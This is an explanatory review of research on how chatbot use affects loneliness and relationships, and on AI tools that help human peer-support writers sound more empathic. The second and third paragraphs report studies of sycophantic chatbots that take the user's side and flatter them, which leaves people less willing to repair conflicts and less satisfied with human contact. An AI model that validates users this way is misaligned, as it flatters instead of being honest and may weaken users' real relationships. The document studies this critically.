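*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use over about a month. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants largely chose how much to use it, and lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot. The result therefore doesn't show that the chatbot made people lonely, though heavy users may still need attention.

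Constant validation may remove useful disagreement. Suppose someone complains every week that an old friend never calls. A sister might eventually reply, "You haven't called her either." The reply is unwelcome, but it might save the friendship. A chatbot that only says how hurtful the silence must be is more comforting, but it gives the person no reason to call. Over time, the sister may also start to seem harsh by comparison.

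Researchers have tested parts of this worry. Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with a chatbot that took their side made people less willing to repair a real conflict. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to a sycophantic AI came to find human interaction more effortful and less satisfying. That could plausibly lead them to see less of their friends, but three weeks is too short to show whether it does.

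PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* covers more speculative evidence, from experiments on whether emotionally intelligent chatbots displace human contact. The researchers suggest limiting the length of sessions or having chatbots encourage people to socialise after emotional conversations. But their participants were university students reacting to imagined scenarios, so the experiments can't show what people do over several months. The treatment trials don't fill this gap, since few of those in the review Yesil summarises followed people for more than three months.

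A better trial would last at least a year and compare a validating chatbot with one that is equally warm but sometimes disagrees. People who feel understood by a chatbot may not notice that others have stopped calling, so besides asking participants about loneliness, researchers would count their calls and visits to friends and ask the friends how the relationship was going.

### AI as a helper to human writers

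One way to keep people in contact is to have AI help the friend or volunteer who is replying. In the best-known experiment, which predates ChatGPT, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022, *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*) recruited 300 users of TalkLife, an online peer-support platform. After brief training in empathy, each participant replied to ten existing posts. Half could ask an AI system called HAILEY for suggestions, such as replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!"

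AI help improved the replies, but only slightly. The reported 19.6% increase in empathy is a rise from 1.48 to 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 6, as scored by another AI model, or about 5% of the scale. Other TalkLife users preferred the replies written with AI help 47% of the time and those written without it 37% of the time, and judged the rest equal. Leaving out the ties, they preferred the AI-assisted reply in about 56% of the comparisons.

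People who said they found it hard to write supportive replies gained most. They averaged 1.74 with AI help and 1.25 without it, compared with 1.79 and 1.60 for everyone else, so the help almost closed the gap between the two groups. Participants who had access to the AI but never asked for suggestions averaged 1.13. The researchers take this as a sign that the AI could have helped them, but people without access averaged 1.48, so those who ignored it were probably less skilled or less motivated to begin with.

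Nobody in distress received any of these replies, because the posts were old. The experiment shows that AI can help people write more empathic messages, but not that those messages comfort anyone. The researchers also removed posts about suicide and self-harm, where a volunteer might most need help and a bad suggestion could do the most harm.

Such a tool could also help with reappraisal. *AI Helps Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences* (Sidik, 2026) gives the example of someone whose friend forgot her promise to buy them a birthday dinner. A helpful reappraisal is that the friend probably had a busy week and that her offer shows she cares. People judged GPT-4's reappraisals more effective than 80% of those by human writers, though the lead shrank when they knew an AI had written them. Amit Goldenberg, who worked on the research, suggests that AI could offer wording to helpline volunteers,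 who sometimes end a conversation because they don't know what to say. The caller would still be talking to a person. Researchers would need to test this with callers before assuming it works, since reading suggestions during a call could distract the volunteer from listening.

It is less clear whether people keep the skill once the AI is gone. The TalkLife participants had help available for all ten posts, so the experiment couldn't measure what they had learned. About 65% of those who consulted HAILEY used its suggestions directly, usually by clicking a button to insert them, which probably teaches less than rewriting them. About 70% said they felt more confident afterwards, but Kumar and colleagues found that people are poor judges of how well they show understanding.

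Their coaching experiment gives better evidence of learning, because participants received the AI's feedback only between conversations and still improved. This shows that the skill can last several minutes without help. To find out whether it lasts for months, researchers could coach volunteers for a few weeks, withdraw the AI, and later compare their conversations with those of volunteers who had never used it. They should also ask the volunteers' conversation partners whether they felt better.
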